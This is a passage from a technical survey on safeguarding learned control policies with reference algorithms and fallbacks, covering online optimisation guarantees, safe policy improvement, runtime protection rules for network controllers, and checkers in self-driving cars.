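The proof is by induction, like the one for the recoverable set. Both programs start from the same position, so the reference's first action is in the allowed set. If the constraint holds at one step, the system can take the reference's action at the next, because the reserve covers any extra switching cost. The allowed set is therefore never empty. Since the reserve is never negative, the system's total cost never exceeds (1 + λ) times the reference's, whatever actions the learned policy outputs.

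Some costs are known only after a delay, as when a control centre sends a drone the velocity of its landing target several steps after the drone needed it. RCL then also reserves an upper bound on how much the unknown hitting cost could add, and replaces the bound with the actual cost when it arrives. This bound requires smooth costs, meaning a small change in the action can't cause a sudden jump in cost.

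The constraint is in effect a tolerance that changes from step to step. RCL always accepts a proposal if its squared distance from the reference's action is below a fixed multiple of the reference's cost in that step. The learned policy therefore has more freedom where the reference performs badly and almost none where the reference's cost is near zero, apart from any margin the policy has built up in earlier steps.

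This is why RCL can't always follow perfect advice. If the reference's cost is zero in the first few steps, the limit, 1.1 times that cost, is also zero, and the system has to copy the reference even if the learned policy's proposals are optimal. Earlier work had shown that, in general, no algorithm for this class of problems can combine a consistency of exactly 1 with finite robustness. Li and colleagues found, however, that a large enough λ achieves both if the reference's switching cost never falls below some positive amount. A reference that tracks a constantly moving object could meet this condition.

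### Training with the projection in place

Designers usually train the policy on its own and add the correction afterwards, so the policy learns to make good proposals even though the system may execute different actions. RCL's training instead minimises the cost of the projected actions. This requires calculating how a small change in the policy's weights would alter each projected action. The calculation has to run back through the whole sequence because each allowed set depends on the cost already incurred.

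This is compatible with the pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues, in which policies learned badly when a fallback replaced their unrecoverable actions. Those policies were tested without the fallback, whereas RCL's policy always runs with the projection in place.

Li and colleagues tested RCL on battery management for electric-vehicle charging stations, using public data from the Dutch company ElaadNL. The reference was ROBD, an established online algorithm with a proven worst-case bound. The figures below are costs relative to the offline optimum, so 1.00 would be perfect.

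| Method | Average cost | Worst test case |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 1.07 | 3.26 |
| Reference alone | 1.60 | 1.73 |
| RCL, λ = 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.77 |
| RCL, λ = 1 | 1.11 | 1.29 |
| RCL, λ = 5 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| λ = 1, policy trained without the projection | 1.24 | 2.42 |

With λ = 1, the combination had a better worst case than either program alone, because the learned policy did well on days that were hard for the reference. Much of this improvement came from training the policy with the projection in place. The tightest budget, λ = 0.6, did worse than λ = 1 on both measures. A stricter guarantee lowers the upper bound on cost, but it may also prevent savings that would have kept the cost well below that bound.

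The guarantee for λ = 1 is much weaker than the measured result. It allows twice the reference's cost, which on these test cases could reach 3.46 times the optimum. RCL came close to that limit in a stress test that added random noise to 5% of the cases. Its worst case rose to between 2.5 and 3.2, depending on the noise, while the learned policy alone reached between 6.5 and 11.7. The version trained without the projection stayed at 2.42, so the special training lost its worst-case advantage on unfamiliar data, although its average cost was still lower. The reference alone stayed at 1.73, so it suits an operator who cares only about the worst case, while RCL suits one who cares about the total cost over a year.

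The same idea works for scarce resources. *Online Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers systems such as AI services that run on stored renewable energy. The aim is to get as much use as possible out of the energy, so the constraint sets a minimum for the system's performance relative to the reference's. The reserve ensures that the system can still meet this minimum in later rounds.

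### Averages, penalties and coin tosses

RCL changes a proposal only when the budget requires it. Taking a weighted average of the two actions is simpler, and it works well when costs are convex, meaning that the averaged action never costs more than the same weighted average of the two costs. If charging at 20 kW costs 6 and charging at 30 kW costs 10, then charging at 25 kW costs at most 8. Averaging is therefore never worse, on average, than choosing between the two actions at random with the same weights. Christianson and colleagues use this to turn a randomised algorithm into a deterministic one with the same guarantee.

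The set of safe steering actions around an obstacle isn't convex, so averaging a swerve to the left with one to the right leads to a collision. Choosing one of the two actions avoids this, as long as the checker then keeps to that side, because a car that switches sides halfway may still hit the obstacle.

Another method takes the objective that the reference minimises and adds a penalty for distance from the learned policy's proposed action. *Expert-Calibrated Learning for Online Optimization with Switching Costs* (Li, Yang and Ren, 2022) uses this method in an algorithm called EC-L2O. Suppose the objective is (*x* − 20)², so the reference chooses 20, and the learned policy proposes 24. With a penalty of (*x* − 24)², the best choice is 22, and tripling the penalty moves it to 23. The result here is a weighted average of the two proposals, but if the objective rose more steeply above 20,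 the result would stay closer to the reference's choice.

EC-L2O also accounts for the correction during training, and the paper proves that the correction improves the learned policy's worst case when the policy's errors are large. But the penalty doesn't cap the cost at a chosen multiple of the reference's. In the battery test, EC-L2O averaged 1.17 times the optimum and reached 2.06 times in the worst case, both worse than RCL with λ = 1.

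*Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that adds advice to an existing algorithm. At each step, the new algorithm follows the advice with probability τ and otherwise does what the original would have done, so choosing between them requires no cost calculation.

One of their examples is caching, in which a computer must decide which page to remove from its full fast memory when a new one arrives. With room for 100 pages and τ = 0.5, the expected number of cache misses is at most about 4 times the optimum if all the advice is good and about 21 times if it is all bad, compared with about 10 times for the original algorithm. Raising τ to 0.9 lowers the bound for good advice to 2.2 times the optimum but increases the bound for bad advice to 100 times.

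The rule assumes that the advice is something the original algorithm might have chosen. A deterministic reference has only one possible choice at each step, so any advice that met this condition would match the reference, and the coin toss would change nothing. The algorithms that Dallot and colleagues convert all make random choices. For advice of mixed quality, their model also assumes that each piece is good or bad independently of the rest, which doesn't fit a policy that fails repeatedly while there is fog.

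### The price of staying close to the advice

RCL's guarantee is tight relative to the reference. A designer who trusts the learned policy more may instead want a guarantee that is tight relative to its advice, with the reference as protection against disaster. Christianson and colleagues' DART algorithm provides one for metrical task systems, in which a system moves among states and its total cost is the distance it moves plus the service costs of the states it occupies. One example is deciding how many servers to keep running in a data centre.

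For any ε above zero, DART's expected cost is at most (1 + ε) times the cost of the advice and at most 2^O(1/ε) times the cost of the reference. The exponent O(1/ε) grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, so halving ε can square the second factor.

DART follows the advice with probability *w* and the reference otherwise. It keeps *w* at 1 as long as the reference's total cost is at least ε/4 of the advice's. With ε = 0.2, the advice can cost twenty times as much as the reference before DART starts to move away from it. After that, DART lowers *w* at each step by

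[(ε/2) × *A* + (1 − *w*) × *S*] / (2*d*),

where *A* is the advice's total cost for the step, *S* is the service-cost part of it, and *d* is the distance between the advice's state and the reference's at the previous step. The shift is slower when the two are far apart because moving between them costs more. If the reference's total climbs back above the threshold, *w* returns to 1.

Christianson and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the exponential penalty in general. Their example has positions at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on along a line, and the system starts at 1. At step *t*, only positions 0 and 2^*t* are usable. Moving to 0 and staying there costs 1 in total. The advice instead moves to 2, then 4, then 8, and each move costs twice as much as the one before.

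The algorithm can't move entirely to position 0 at once, because the advice might still turn out to be right. Position 0 could become unusable at the next step, and an algorithm there would then have to travel the whole distance to the advice's position. To keep its cost within a factor of (1 + ε) of the advice's cost if that happens, the algorithm can have moved at most kε/2 of its probability to 0 after k steps. Abandoning the advice completely therefore takes 2/ε steps, and the cost of following it doubles at each step.

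By the end, the algorithm's expected cost is at least 6.5 times that of the low-cost solution for ε = 0.5, about 204 times for ε = 0.2 and about 105,000 times for ε = 0.1. *The Price of Near-Perfect Consistency in Online Metric Matching with Predictions* (2026) gives a sharper result for this kind of problem, showing that the unavoidable factor is roughly exp(2/ε) as ε becomes small. DART's original analysis had shown only that a factor of exp(4/ε) was enough.

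The example depends on distances that keep doubling, but most machines have a limited range. A valve, for instance, can't go further than fully open. If the advice and the reference are never more than a distance *D* apart, DART's cost is at most (4 + 4/ε) times the reference's cost plus (4/ε + 2) × *D*. For ε = 0.1, that is 44 times the reference's cost plus 42*D*. This is far better than an exponential factor but still a weak guarantee in practice.

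In caching experiments on records of social-network check-ins and New York bicycle trips, DART's reference was a standard rule that removes the least recently used page. Christianson and colleagues compared DART with two earlier algorithms that also switch between the advice and the reference. On the bicycle data, DART did slightly better at every level of noise in the advice. On the check-in data, it did better when the noise was low or moderate and worse when it was high, because DART's ε is fixed in advance and doesn't adapt to poor advice.

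### Dispatching a power plant

*Robust machine-learned algorithms for efficient grid operation* (Christianson, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a more realistic industrial task, running a simulated power plant. The plant has three gas turbines and one steam turbine, and it has to meet changing demand for electricity and steam. The operator pays for fuel and for ramping (changing the turbines' output).

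The reference algorithm, Greedy, chooses the cheapest settings for the current 15-minute period and ignores later periods. A planner that looks six periods ahead can reduce ramping costs, but it took about 45 minutes to compute one day's decisions, while Greedy took 30 seconds. The learned policy, a neural network trained to do the same task as the planner, took less than two seconds.

The combined algorithm, RobustML, switches between the two programs. It starts with the learned policy and changes to Greedy when two conditions hold: the learned policy's cost since the last change to Greedy (or since the start, if there has been none) is at least 2*D*/ε, and Greedy's total cost is less than δ times the learned policy's. The cost in the first condition includes what the learned policy would have incurred while Greedy was in control. Here *D* is the largest possible distance between the two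 programs' settings, and the designer chooses ε and δ. The first condition limits how often the system incurs switching costs. RobustML returns to the learned policy once Greedy's total cost is at least δ times the learned policy's.

The total cost is at most (1 + ε + δ) times the learned policy's cost, and also at most (1 + (1 + ε)/δ) times Greedy's cost plus (1 + 2/ε) × *D*. With ε = δ = 1, both factors are 3 and the added term is 3*D*. With ε = δ = 0.1, the total cost is at most 1.2 times the learned policy's, but the limit relative to Greedy rises to 12 times Greedy's cost plus 21*D*.

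With accurate forecasts of demand and weather, the learned policy beat Greedy, and RobustML saved 10–15% over Greedy. As Christianson and colleagues added noise to the forecasts, the learned policy became worse than Greedy. With ε and δ at 0.7 or 1, RobustML kept most of the benefit of good forecasts and came close to Greedy or beat it when the forecasts were bad. With both at 0.1, it stayed with the learned policy for too long, because at δ = 0.1 RobustML switches away from it only once it costs more than ten times as much as Greedy.

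Wind power made demand on the turbines more variable. The learned policy's advantage over Greedy grew as wind power increased to about 200 MW, then shrank near 400 MW. With ε = δ = 1, RobustML cost less than either the learned policy or Greedy at every level of wind, because it could use each when that one was doing well. The best setting in these tests therefore had a fairly loose guarantee on both sides, and a designer would need to find it by experiment.

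RobustML penalizes ramping but doesn't enforce a maximum ramp rate, which many real generators have. Switching from one program's settings to the other's could require a faster change than the turbines can make. Christianson and colleagues list strict ramp limits as future work. Until somebody adds them, a real plant would need a separate check on each command.

### Working out what the reference would have spent

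RCL, DART and RobustML all compare the learned policy's cost with that of a reference that may not have been in control. This is possible in the power-plant model because the operator's decisions don't affect the weather or future demand. Once the demand is known, a computer can calculate what Greedy would have spent, including the cost of ramping from Greedy's own previous settings.

The reference's performance is harder to estimate for a building, because the reference might have left the rooms a degree warmer an hour ago, which would change how much cooling they need now. The electricity meter records only what the actual system used, so the checker needs a simulation of the building under the reference's control. Driving is harder still, because other drivers would have reacted differently to the reference's actions.

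Overestimating the reference's cost weakens the guarantee. In the earlier example, the checker estimated that cost at 10 per step and allowed a total of 44 after four steps. If the actual cost were 9 per step, the reference's total would be 36, and the limit of 44 would allow an excess of 22% instead of the intended 10%. A designer who can bound the error should calculate the limit from the lowest plausible cost for the reference.

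*Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (Cosa and Elias) studies a version of the problem in which the system can consult only one of several programs at each step. A program's cost includes the move from its previous state, so the system can calculate that cost only if it has also consulted the program earlier. When the cost can't be calculated reliably at runtime, designers can run both programs offline under identical conditions and use the results to decide which to trust.

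## Using past comparisons to decide which algorithm to trust

If engineers have run a learned policy and a reference algorithm many times under the same conditions and recorded which did better, a checker can use that record to choose between them. Unlike a cost budget, this method doesn't require an estimate of the cost the reference would have incurred so far. The choice is harder when the record is thin or mixed. Some designers then let the reference act unless the evidence favours the learned action. Others let the learned policy act unless it enters a state where the reference has done better before.

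### Copying the reference where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) is an early statement of the first default. Its method, SPIBB, trains a new policy using only a log of past operation. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state in the log. If the count is below a threshold *N*, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline (here the reference). The remaining probability goes to the action with the best estimated result among those that meet the threshold.

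Suppose that in some state the baseline goes right 40% of the time, up 30%, down 20% and left 10%. The log contains three examples of going left and at least 60 of each other action, and *N* is 20. SPIBB keeps left at 10%, regardless of how those three examples turned out. If up has the best estimate among the other three actions, it gets the remaining 90%.

This prevents a common failure of learning from logs. If a rare action turned out well once by chance, a learner that ignores how little data it has may choose that action every time. Laroche and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares, where a move went in the requested direction 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 random logs and averaged the scores of the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average, but its worst policies did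 very badly, sometimes even with large logs. SPIBB's worst policies did at least as well as the baseline, with slight exceptions when the threshold was low and the log covered only ten journeys.

SPIBB also has a proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true score is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = 4*V*/(1 − γ) × √[(2/*N*) × ln(2 × *S* × *A* × 2^*S*/δ)] − estimated improvement.

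Here *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *V* the largest possible score and γ the discount applied to later rewards. For the grid, with γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and *N* = 20, the first term is about 128. No policy can score above 0.6, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million examples of each action in each state.

The experiments therefore support a threshold of 20, but the theorem doesn't. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, likewise found that the bounds need huge amounts of data before they become useful. This is partly because the 2^*S* in the formula makes the required count grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* (2023) reduces the requirement when each action can lead to only a few next states. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues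 also showed that a claimed safety proof fails for the variant in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which permits small departures from the baseline where data are scarce, and they developed a corrected version.

SPIBB cannot improve on a deterministic reference using only that reference's log, because every alternative action has a count of zero and SPIBB copies the reference everywhere. The log has to include other actions, but it need not come from the reference. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with random actions instead, SPIBB still beat the competing methods, although it was not completely safe with small logs and low thresholds.

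Exact counts also fail when states are continuous, because the same state almost never recurs. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues instead added up how similar each past case was to the present one. A standard deep-learning method did worse than the baseline on average, while the SPIBB version did better with a threshold of 1 or more. With a threshold of 8 or more, the SPIBB version also did better in the worst tenth of runs.

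### Taking over state by state

SPIBB determines before deployment where the new policy may depart from the reference. The method in *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (Gassert and Althoff, 2024) determines this at every step, while the policy is still learning on the real system. Gassert and Althoff call this "shadow mode", although the learned policy takes control in some states.

In one version, a second network called a critic estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. The system executes the learned action if

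*Q*(*s*, learned action) > *Q*(*s*, reference action),

and otherwise executes the reference action. In the other version, the learned policy outputs an extra number between 0 and 1 along with its action, and takes control when that number exceeds a threshold.

The test task was to move a point across a square to a target, usually with a wall in the square. The reference headed straight for the target and got stuck if the wall was in the way. A learned policy trained alone, with a reward only for arriving, never learned the task because its random early movements didn't reach the target. With both versions of shadow mode, the combination of learned policy and reference beat the reference alone. The combination still used the reference's action in over 90% of steps, and in an example that Gassert and Althoff mapped, the learned policy took over mainly behind the wall.

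The second version worked with this simple reward only when Gassert and Althoff added a penalty for deviating from the reference's action. Without it, the learned policy left every decision to the reference algorithm and stopped searching for better actions.

The critic's comparison is weaker evidence than SPIBB's counts because it doesn't require a minimum amount of data or a margin. Training also pushes the learned policy toward actions the critic rates highly, including those it overrates. The critic's estimates are random at first, so the learned policy often gets control before there is any reason to trust it. This did little harm in the test, where the point stayed in place when it hit the wall, but it could damage a real machine.

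*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) uses a related test based on the best critic value seen so far in the episode. A learned action that fails the test can still go ahead, with a probability that shrinks as the episode continues. This helps the policy explore during training, but it also prevents the reference from reliably blocking bad actions.

### Changing a spacecraft's controller only for a predicted gain

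*Paired-Outcome Learning for Selective Spacecraft Attitude Capture under Torque Limits* applies a stricter version of the first default. A spacecraft must turn towards a target direction and stop there, with limited torque and without its inertia being known exactly. Turning faster reduces the time spent pointing the wrong way, but the spacecraft may overshoot if it brakes less strongly than expected. Once per manoeuvre, a selector chooses between the existing controller, a moderately faster setting and a fast one.

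To train the selector, the researchers simulated all three choices in 108 situations, with the same spacecraft and sensor noise each time. They ran every manoeuvre to the end, because a higher speed changes the later braking as well as the next movement. One set of models then learned to predict failure and another learned to predict the gain, defined as

gain = ln(existing controller's error / alternative's error),

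where the error is the pointing error added up over the manoeuvre. The selector changes the controller only if:

- the situation is close enough to those in the training data;
- the alternative's failure score is at most 0.02;
- the predicted gain is above 0.02 after subtracting a correction of about 0.003.

The last condition means that the predicted error has to be at least 2.3% lower than the existing controller's. In 48 new test manoeuvres, the results were:

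| Policy | Reduction in total error | Manoeuvres made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Always moderately faster | 3.61% | 10 |
| Always fast | 4.81% | 11 |
| Highest predicted gain, without the other checks | 5.84% | 4 |
| Selector with all checks | 4.67% | 0 |

The full selector changed the controller in 17 manoeuvres, improving all of them, and kept the existing controller in the other 31. Forcing a faster setting in those 31 made up to 11 of them worse, one by 78.6%, but improved some others. The selector missed those improvements, so its total reduction was smaller than that from always using the fast setting or choosing the highest predicted gain, but larger than that from the moderately faster setting.

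Seventeen changes are too few to show that harm is rare. Even if the manoeuvres were a random sample, a true harm rate of 16% would produce no bad results in 17 changes about one time in twenty. Only one alternative failed in the development data, so the failure models' threshold of 0.02 can't be read as a 2% chance of failure. Every policy in the table completed all 48 test manoeuvres, so the selector avoided losses of accuracy but had no failures to prevent.

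The experiment is good evidence for keeping a working controller until there is a reason to change it. It is weaker evidence about whether that controller should be hand-designed, because the existing controller also contained a learned component.

### Reverting when conditions look unfamiliar

The opposite default is to use the learned policy until something goes wrong. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) proposed an early version for video streaming. The learned policy, Pensieve, chooses the quality of each short segment of a video. Higher quality looks better, but playback stops if the connection is too slow for it. The fallback was Buffer-Based, a simple rule that chooses the quality from the amount of video already downloaded.

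Rotman and colleagues compared three signals for switching to the fallback. The first was whether recent network speeds looked unlike those in the training data. The second was disagreement among five copies of the policy, trained from different random starting points. The third was disagreement among five networks that predicted future reward. They set the thresholds so that the three versions performed equally well under familiar conditions, then tested them on 30 mismatched pairs of training and test data.

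Under familiar conditions, Pensieve alone did best, the protected versions came second and Buffer-Based came last. With mismatched data, Pensieve usually did worse than Buffer-Based and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. All three signals improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results. Checking for unfamiliar network speeds gave the best average and worst-case results. Disagreement among the policies gave the poorest protection, with an average below random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies disagreed even under familiar conditions because they had learned different but equally good strategies, so the threshold had to be loose.

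Unfamiliar conditions are only indirect evidence that the fallback would do better, because a policy may cope well with a network it has never seen and may have a consistent weakness on one it has seen often. Comparing the policy's results directly with the fallback's can reveal both cases.

### Searching for avoidable losses

Hongyu Hè, Minhao Jin and Maria Apostolaki at Princeton make that comparison with REGUARD, a system they present in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*. REGUARD looks for conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than a reference, then turns these into simple rules. Besides Pensieve, they tested it on Sage, which controls how fast a computer sends data, and Park, which assigns jobs to servers.

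The search maximises regret. For a sequence of network conditions *e*,

regret(*e*) = best reference's score in *e* − learned controller's score in *e*.

Suppose the learned controller scores 5 during a near-outage, where the best reference scores 6, and 30 on a fast connection, where the best reference scores 90. Regret, the best reference's score minus the learned controller's, is 1 in the near-outage and 60 on the fast connection. A search for high regret would therefore select the fast connection, whereas a search for low scores would select the near-outage, where nothing could have helped much. In a real example of this kind, Sage treated occasional packet loss on a fast link as congestion and got 94% less throughput than BBR, a standard hand-designed controller.

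The search has two levels. The outer level is a learning program that chooses the conditions step by step and is rewarded for increasing the regret. The inner level finds the best reference for those conditions. For Sage, it takes the best of three established controllers, BBR, Cubic and NewReno. For Park, it takes the best of three rules: one sends each job to the server that will finish it first, another to the server with the shortest queue, and the third to the fastest server. Using several references makes the comparison depend less on the weaknesses of any single one.

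Pensieve's reference, by contrast, tries every possible sequence of quality levels for the next few segments, using the network speeds that will actually occur. These speeds aren't available to a real controller in advance, so part of Pensieve's regret is unavoidable. The figures for Sage and Park are a fairer measure of avoidable loss, because their references could run in practice.

Hè and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the search can fall short. Let *R* be the regret against the best policy in the reference class, and *R̂* the regret against the practical reference that the search uses. *R̂* can't exceed *R*, because the practical reference can't beat the best one. Suppose the search comes within ε of the highest possible *R̂*, and the practical reference falls at most δ short of the best one in the true worst case. Then

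*R*(found) ≥ *R̂*(found) ≥ *R̂*(worst) − ε ≥ *R*(worst) − δ − ε.

If the worst regret is 60, ε is 8 and δ is 5, the search finds a case with a regret of at least 47. But the theorem assumes that the search comes within ε and doesn't show how to measure ε or δ. So an operator learns that a regret as large as the one found is possible, but can't rule out a larger one.

### Turning losses into rules

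To compare Sage with its references fairly, Hè and colleagues run all four controllers in lockstep. Each has its own emulated network with its own queues and connection history, so one controller's packets can't delay another's. Every change in speed, delay or packet loss reaches all four networks at the same step. If the networks fall out of step, the system discards the comparison. For Park, the system copies the simulator's complete state and continues the simulation from that copy under each rule.

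REGUARD then labels the states the learned controller passed through. "Back off" means the controller acted too aggressively, and "push harder" means it acted too cautiously. "Abstain" means it should keep its own action, because the regret was small, the reference wasn't reliably better, or the right correction was unclear.

Identifying which decision caused a bad result is difficult. In the written description, a state is risky only if the whole run had high regret and the reference did better from that state onwards. The printed formula includes only the first condition, so it would mark every state in a bad run, including those where the controller acted sensibly. Also, because the controllers run separately, Sage and BBR have different queues and sending rates after a few steps, so a difference in their actions may come from an earlier choice rather than a mistake at that moment.

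A rule-learning program converts the labels into conditions on what the controller can observe. The thresholds are percentiles from normal traffic. One of Sage's rules is roughly:

if packet loss is in the top 5%, delay is in the lowest 25% and the delivery rate is in the lowest 10%, push harder.

Heavy loss would normally be a reason to slow down, but low delay suggests that no queue is building up. Sage has already cut its rate, and the rule raises it by a small fixed amount. Pensieve's rules limit the range of quality levels, and Park's rules limit the choice of servers. If the controller's choice is outside the limits, the system uses the permitted option that the controller ranks highest. A correction therefore doesn't have to match any reference algorithm's action.

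No reference algorithm runs while the protected controller is in use. The checker only compares current measurements with stored thresholds, and the rules take up a few kilobytes. For Sage, total decision time rose from 41% to about 50% of the 10 milliseconds available. A slow or crashed reference can't delay a decision, but the checker can't run one for situations the rules don't cover.

The rules can also help engineers by showing what is wrong with the controller. In one difficult workload, Park sent 97% of the smallest jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle. The rule that picks the server that will finish a job earliest sent 81% of the same jobs to fast servers. Sage recovered too slowly after a drop in network speed. When the speed returned after one long drop, BBR had more than 1,000 packets in transit within 0.95 seconds, while Sage took 1.85 seconds to exceed 100.

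### How much the rules helped

Hè and colleagues summarise the losses they found as 43–64% of achievable performance. That range applies only to Sage and Park, because the researchers report Pensieve's gap on a logarithmic scale, where each extra unit means a gap ten times as large.

| Controller | Average gap found | Gap on normal traffic | Share of gap removed by first rules | Gap found after three rounds |
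|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 4.84 (log scale) | 1.09 (log scale) | 85.0% | 1.24 (log scale) |
| Sage | 63.8% | 1.7% | 80.0% | 3.8% |
| Park | 43.5% | 0.3% | 79.1% | 2.4% |

The first rules were tested on new scenarios of the kind used to learn them. Searching again for weaknesses in the protected controller is a harder test, because the search can look for states that the rules miss. After one round of rules, it still found an average loss of 15.3% for Sage and 6.2% for Park. REGUARD adds such cases to its data and learns the whole rule set again, and most of the improvement came in the first two rounds. (Park's gap started at 33.5% in this experiment, lower than in the main one.)

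On normal traffic, the first rules reduced the gap by 18.7% for Pensieve, 33.4% for Sage and 36.1% for Park. Sage's gap was only 1.7% to begin with, so its improvement was about half a percentage point. More importantly, the protection did no harm on average under these conditions.

Pensieve's huge gap also depends on how extreme the search allows network conditions to be. In one case, Pensieve chose the highest quality, 4,300 kilobits per second, when the connection carried only 1 kilobit per second. At that speed, even a four-second segment at the lowest quality would take 20 minutes to download, and a viewer would probably have given up. An operator should set limits on the search to exclude such conditions before using the regret figures to decide whether a controller is good enough.

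### Rules or retraining

An alternative is to fine-tune the controller by training it further on the scenarios where it did badly. Hè and colleagues found that their rules gave more protection overall than fine-tuning or training on increasingly difficult scenarios. Retraining also widened the gap on normal traffic, by up to 24% for Pensieve and 81% for Park. Sage's gap grew about fifteenfold in the worst case, to roughly a quarter of achievable performance. A network uses the same weights in every situation, so training Sage to send faster during packet loss can change what it does elsewhere, whereas a rule changes the action only when it applies.

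But the comparison puts retraining at a disadvantage, especially for Sage. Sage was fine-tuned on recordings of its own behaviour in the difficult scenarios, and those recordings contain few examples of better behaviour. REGUARD could derive its rules from the reference algorithms' successful runs. A fairer test would give both methods the same information.

Retraining worked much better in *CCLab*, by Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), which trains an adversary to create difficult conditions for network controllers. After retraining on those conditions, a learned controller called Orca used 91.7% of the available bandwidth under attack, up from 85.5%, and its performance on normal traffic changed by less than 1%. Rules still have the advantage that an engineer can read them, remove one and know which decisions will change.

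### Choosing the default

The right default depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose the learned action would gain *G* if it is better than the reference's and lose *L* if it is worse. It is worth taking only if its chance of being better is above

*L*/(*G* + *L*).

If the possible gain and loss from switching to the learned policy are equal, the chance of a gain has to be above one half to justify the switch. If a faster spacecraft manoeuvre would either reduce the error by 7% or increase it by 79%, the chance of a reduction has to be above 92%. An operator with little evidence can't be that confident and should keep the existing controller. In video streaming, a poor choice usually just lowers picture quality somewhat or causes a short pause, so it makes more sense to let a policy with a good average record continue.

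If only the average matters, the stricter checks may not be worthwhile even for the spacecraft. Taking the highest predicted gain reduced total error by 5.84%, against 4.67% with all the checks. The reduction was smaller with the checks because of false rejections, but four fewer manoeuvres went worse than before. The checks are therefore worthwhile if each manoeuvre matters individually, as when a missed observation can't be repeated.

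Designers can also use statistics to limit how often they accept a policy that is worse than the baseline. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), the learner may decline to choose where the evidence is unclear, and the baseline decides instead. The method adopts the combined policy only if a cautious estimate shows it beats the baseline. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, it adopted a worse policy at most 5% of the time. The limit applies to the policy as a whole, so an adopted policy can still make individual decisions that are worse than the baseline's.

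Relying on the reference hurts performance when the reference is poor. Laroche and colleagues varied the quality of the baseline in randomly generated tasks. SPIBB was too cautious when the baseline was bad and the log was small, and ordinary learning did better even in its worst runs. When the baseline was very good, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs.

A hand-designed algorithm isn't necessarily more robust than a learned one. When Chen and colleagues attacked each controller with bandwidth changes tailored to its weaknesses, bandwidth use fell by 12% for Orca and 7% for Canopy, both learned controllers, but by 17–30% for four hand-designed ones. Each drop is relative to that controller's own normal level, so the figures can't be used to rank the controllers on the same network. But because hand-designed algorithms have weaknesses too, an operator choosing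 a default would want to search for failures on both sides. REGUARD searches for the learned controller's failures, but not for conditions in which the references do much worse than the learned controller.

The choice also depends on how well past data cover the present case. SPIBB checks this with its counts, and the spacecraft selector measures the distance to its training examples. Both return control to the reference when the case is unfamiliar. REGUARD has no such check, so the learned controller acts whenever no rule applies, even in a completely new situation. REGUARD's rules do work to some extent beyond the data they came from. They removed 98.5% of Sage's gap on scenarios from a different search method, but only 22% of Pensieve's and 36% of Park's on scenarios from another such method.

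For a learned policy with a strong record, it is probably best to combine the two kinds of evidence. Rules like REGUARD's would correct known weaknesses, and a test like the one Rotman and colleagues used to detect unfamiliar network speeds would switch to the reference algorithm in new situations. This test would sacrifice some performance under familiar conditions, as even their best version did with Pensieve.

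## Self-driving cars: a second driving system, a trajectory checker or neither

Several leading developers of self-driving cars now let a large neural network propose the car's trajectory (its planned positions and speeds over the next few seconds), but they disagree about what should check it. NVIDIA runs a complete conventional driving system beside the network. Waymo, whose robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, uses a separate program that checks each proposed trajectory but doesn't drive the car. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi emphasise a single "end-to-end" network, which turns sensor data directly into steering commands or a trajectory.

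How much harm a bad decision can do depends partly on whether a person is supervising. NVIDIA's system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA is Level 2, which means a person watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, so they have to reach safety on their own within the area and conditions they were designed for, and no driver is there to correct a mistake that Waymo's checker misses.

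### NVIDIA's second driver

In the CLA, an end-to-end model does the core driving while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel, according to NVIDIA's announcement of the system. A stack is the whole set of programs that turns a car's sensor readings into movement. The classical one has separate components for perceiving the road, predicting what others will do and planning a route through them. Xinzhou Wu, NVIDIA's head of automotive, said in The Verge's *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026) that the company keeps this stack because engineers can verify each component against ISO 26262, the established safety standard for car electronics. He called the end-to-end model a black box.

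The classical stack can drive the car by itself, so it is a reference algorithm for the same task and far more complex than a Simplex fallback that only brakes. In the keynote transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the stack took five to seven years to build.

A "classical" driving stack can still use machine learning. In its safety report, NVIDIA describes modular driving software that uses more than 20 neural networks alongside conventional algorithms, with a planning module that finds and scores possible trajectories. NVIDIA calls the guardrails in its newer safety software "deterministic, rule-based functions". If the CLA's stack works the same way, its fixed rules rely on perception that is partly learned.

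One of those rules came up when the journalist Ksenia Se rode through San Francisco with Ali Kani, an NVIDIA executive. American drivers may often turn right at a red light after stopping, unless a sign forbids it. The end-to-end model might propose turning into a gap in the traffic, and the classical stack would apply the "no right on red" rule and block the turn. A check for collisions alone would allow the turn if it were physically safe, even where a sign forbids it.

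### How the two systems settle a conflict

NVIDIA's executives have described this decision in different ways. In Huang's version, a "policy and safety evaluator" lets the end-to-end model drive if it is confident that the model can handle the situation safely, and otherwise returns control to the classical stack. This doesn't require comparing the two stacks' actions.

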